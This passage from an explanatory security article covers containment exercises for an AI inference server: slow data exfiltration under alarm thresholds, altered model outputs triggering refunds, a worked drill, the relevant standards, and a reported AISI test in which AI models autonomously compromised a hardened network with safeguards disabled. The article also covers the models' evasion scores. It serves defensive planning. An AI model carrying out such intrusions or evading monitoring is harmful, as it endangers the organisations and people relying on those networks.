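Ten megabytes holds about 1,250 of the shop's prompts. The testers should try a slow transfer as well as a fast one, because sending 50 MB a day, or 6,250 prompts, won't set off an alarm set at 100 MB a day. No volume limit can stop passwords from being stolen, so the time it takes to revoke them matters more. After the Trivy theft that led to the malicious LiteLLM packages, someone began testing stolen credentials within hours.

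To test the protection against altered answers, the testers change refund amounts in the model's output and see whether the application acts on them. If it rejects all 300 changes, the company can be about 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 1% of such changes, because at a 1% acceptance rate the chance of 300 rejections in a row is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). This applies only to the kinds of change the testers tried. The application can't recognize all undeserved refunds at the correct price, so for those the testers should check that automatic refunds stop at the daily cap of 2,000 euros.

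Isolation time is measured until the testers have lost every connection, including those they opened earlier, and revocation time until every credential they copied has failed. Staff may think they have finished revocation sooner, because some tokens keep working until they expire, even after staff delete the associated account. The company should also record how long the first alert took, because a team that noticed nothing for a week could still meet both time limits.

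Suppose the testers start at 10:00. The shop has removed the Kubernetes token from the server, but an old setup script contains another copy, and nobody removed the account's permissions. The testers can send commands to the cluster interface and its eight workloads, so they have reached at least 3 + 9 = 12 systems. At 10:20 they try to send invented prompts to an outside address. The network blocks the attempt, and an alarm goes off a minute later.

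Staff take 29 minutes to isolate the server, until 10:50, because the only person allowed to interrupt refunds is in a meeting. They revoke the last credential at 11:15. The shop meets the criteria for data sent out and revocation, but fails those for systems reached and isolation. It should fail the exercise as a whole, since quick revocation doesn't make up for an intruder who can control the cluster. It needs to remove the account's permissions, authorize more people to isolate the server, and then run the exercise again.

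### Why a scan or a checklist can't replace it

A vulnerability scanner mainly compares installed software with a list of known flaws. The token in the setup script is not a flaw in any product, so it has no CVE. Some scanners also search for stored secrets and might find the token, but they usually wouldn't show that an attacker could use it to reach eight workloads. No scanner can measure how long staff take to isolate a server.

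A compliance checklist records whether a control exists. An organization can truthfully report that its inference server has a network policy even if the cluster's networking software ignores the policy. Testers would discover this as soon as they made a connection that the policy should have blocked.

The company still needs the scan, because testers who start inside the server learn little about how an attacker would get there. Passing the test also shows only that the routes they tried are blocked. The exercise is worth repeating whenever the server gains an important permission or connection, not just once a year.

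### What the standards require

NIST, CISA, ETSI and OWASP publish relevant guidance, but none of it legally requires a private company like the shop to run this exercise.

The most complete formal standard is the European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and include securing the infrastructure, testing, installing updates and monitoring the system's behavior. ETSI has a separate document on how to assess conformity with the standard.

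National standards bodies had to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards by September 30, 2026. That deadline applies only to those bodies, not to companies. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian edition, lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard. A customer can still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

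NIST's work is less advanced. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt the agency's general catalog of security controls to AI. US federal agencies must already use that catalog for their own systems. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026, which NIST (2026) plans to include in two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. NIST also plans an overlay for generative AI, the one most relevant to a language model server, but the project page listed no draft of it when last updated on October 20, 2026. NIST renamed the project that day, so it appears as COSAiS in older documents and COSIS in newer ones. NIST says organizations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them.

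In August 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the Ray flaw within three days. The order did not bind private companies, though they would be wise to move as fast. It covered one flaw and was not a test of how far an intruder could get.

| Guidance | Version or date | What it covers | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | 2.1.1, December 2025 | Security of AI systems from design to disposal | Companies that claim conformity or promise it in a contract |
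| NIST control overlays | Outline, January 2026 | Controls for predictive AI, with other uses planned | Nobody |
| CISA deadline for Ray | August 2026 | Fixing one exploited flaw | US federal agencies |
| OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* | 2025 | Responding to incidents that involve AI | Nobody |

In a report, the consulting firm Booz Allen calls for enforceable deadlines by which operators of critical infrastructure must prove that they can contain an intrusion, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The idea is sound because an exercise gives a regulator better evidence than a completed checklist, though the firm has a commercial interest in it.

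### A hardened network that nobody was watching

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AISI published a test in which AI models attacked a well-designed network that had no security team. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help.

Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks. It imitates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range's builders modeled the likely threats and put the design through a security review. Earlier ranges had a deliberately weak route for models to find, but this one did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI built the range with the security firm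 SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 are from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

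The models had some advantages that an outside attacker might not have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking, so the results don't describe the versions the public can use. The network had automated security controls but no people monitoring it or responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

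In the next version, the institute plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold inside it. The current result is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. This makes it more relevant to containment, even though Zero Energy wasn't a test of an inference server.

AISI's findings support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI uses that rating if, for example, a model needs only a high-level goal to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* seems to conflict with AISI's findings, because it reports no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", and the extra starting access may also explain part of the difference.

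The test is a strong argument against relying on prevention without monitoring. An expert design review and automated controls did not stop the models in any of the 23 completed runs. A 15.4-hour attack that starts when the staff go home at 18:00 finishes at about 09:24 the next morning, so a company that doesn't monitor its network overnight may give the attacker enough time to succeed.

It is unknown how much a security team would have helped. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This suggests the model's ability to stay hidden has not kept up with its ability to attack, so defenders who are watching may have a good chance of noticing it. But Irregular tested attack and evasion in separate tasks, and the scores don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

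Prevention is still worth the effort. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that exploit new weaknesses. Every old flaw the shop fixes therefore removes a route these attackers use. NCSC New Zealand advises organizations to assume that attackers will get in anyway, and to combine minimum security standards with several layers of defense and monitoring.

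The organization should hold at least one exercise at night or on a weekend, because a team that can isolate a server within 15 minutes on a Tuesday morning may take hours on a Sunday.
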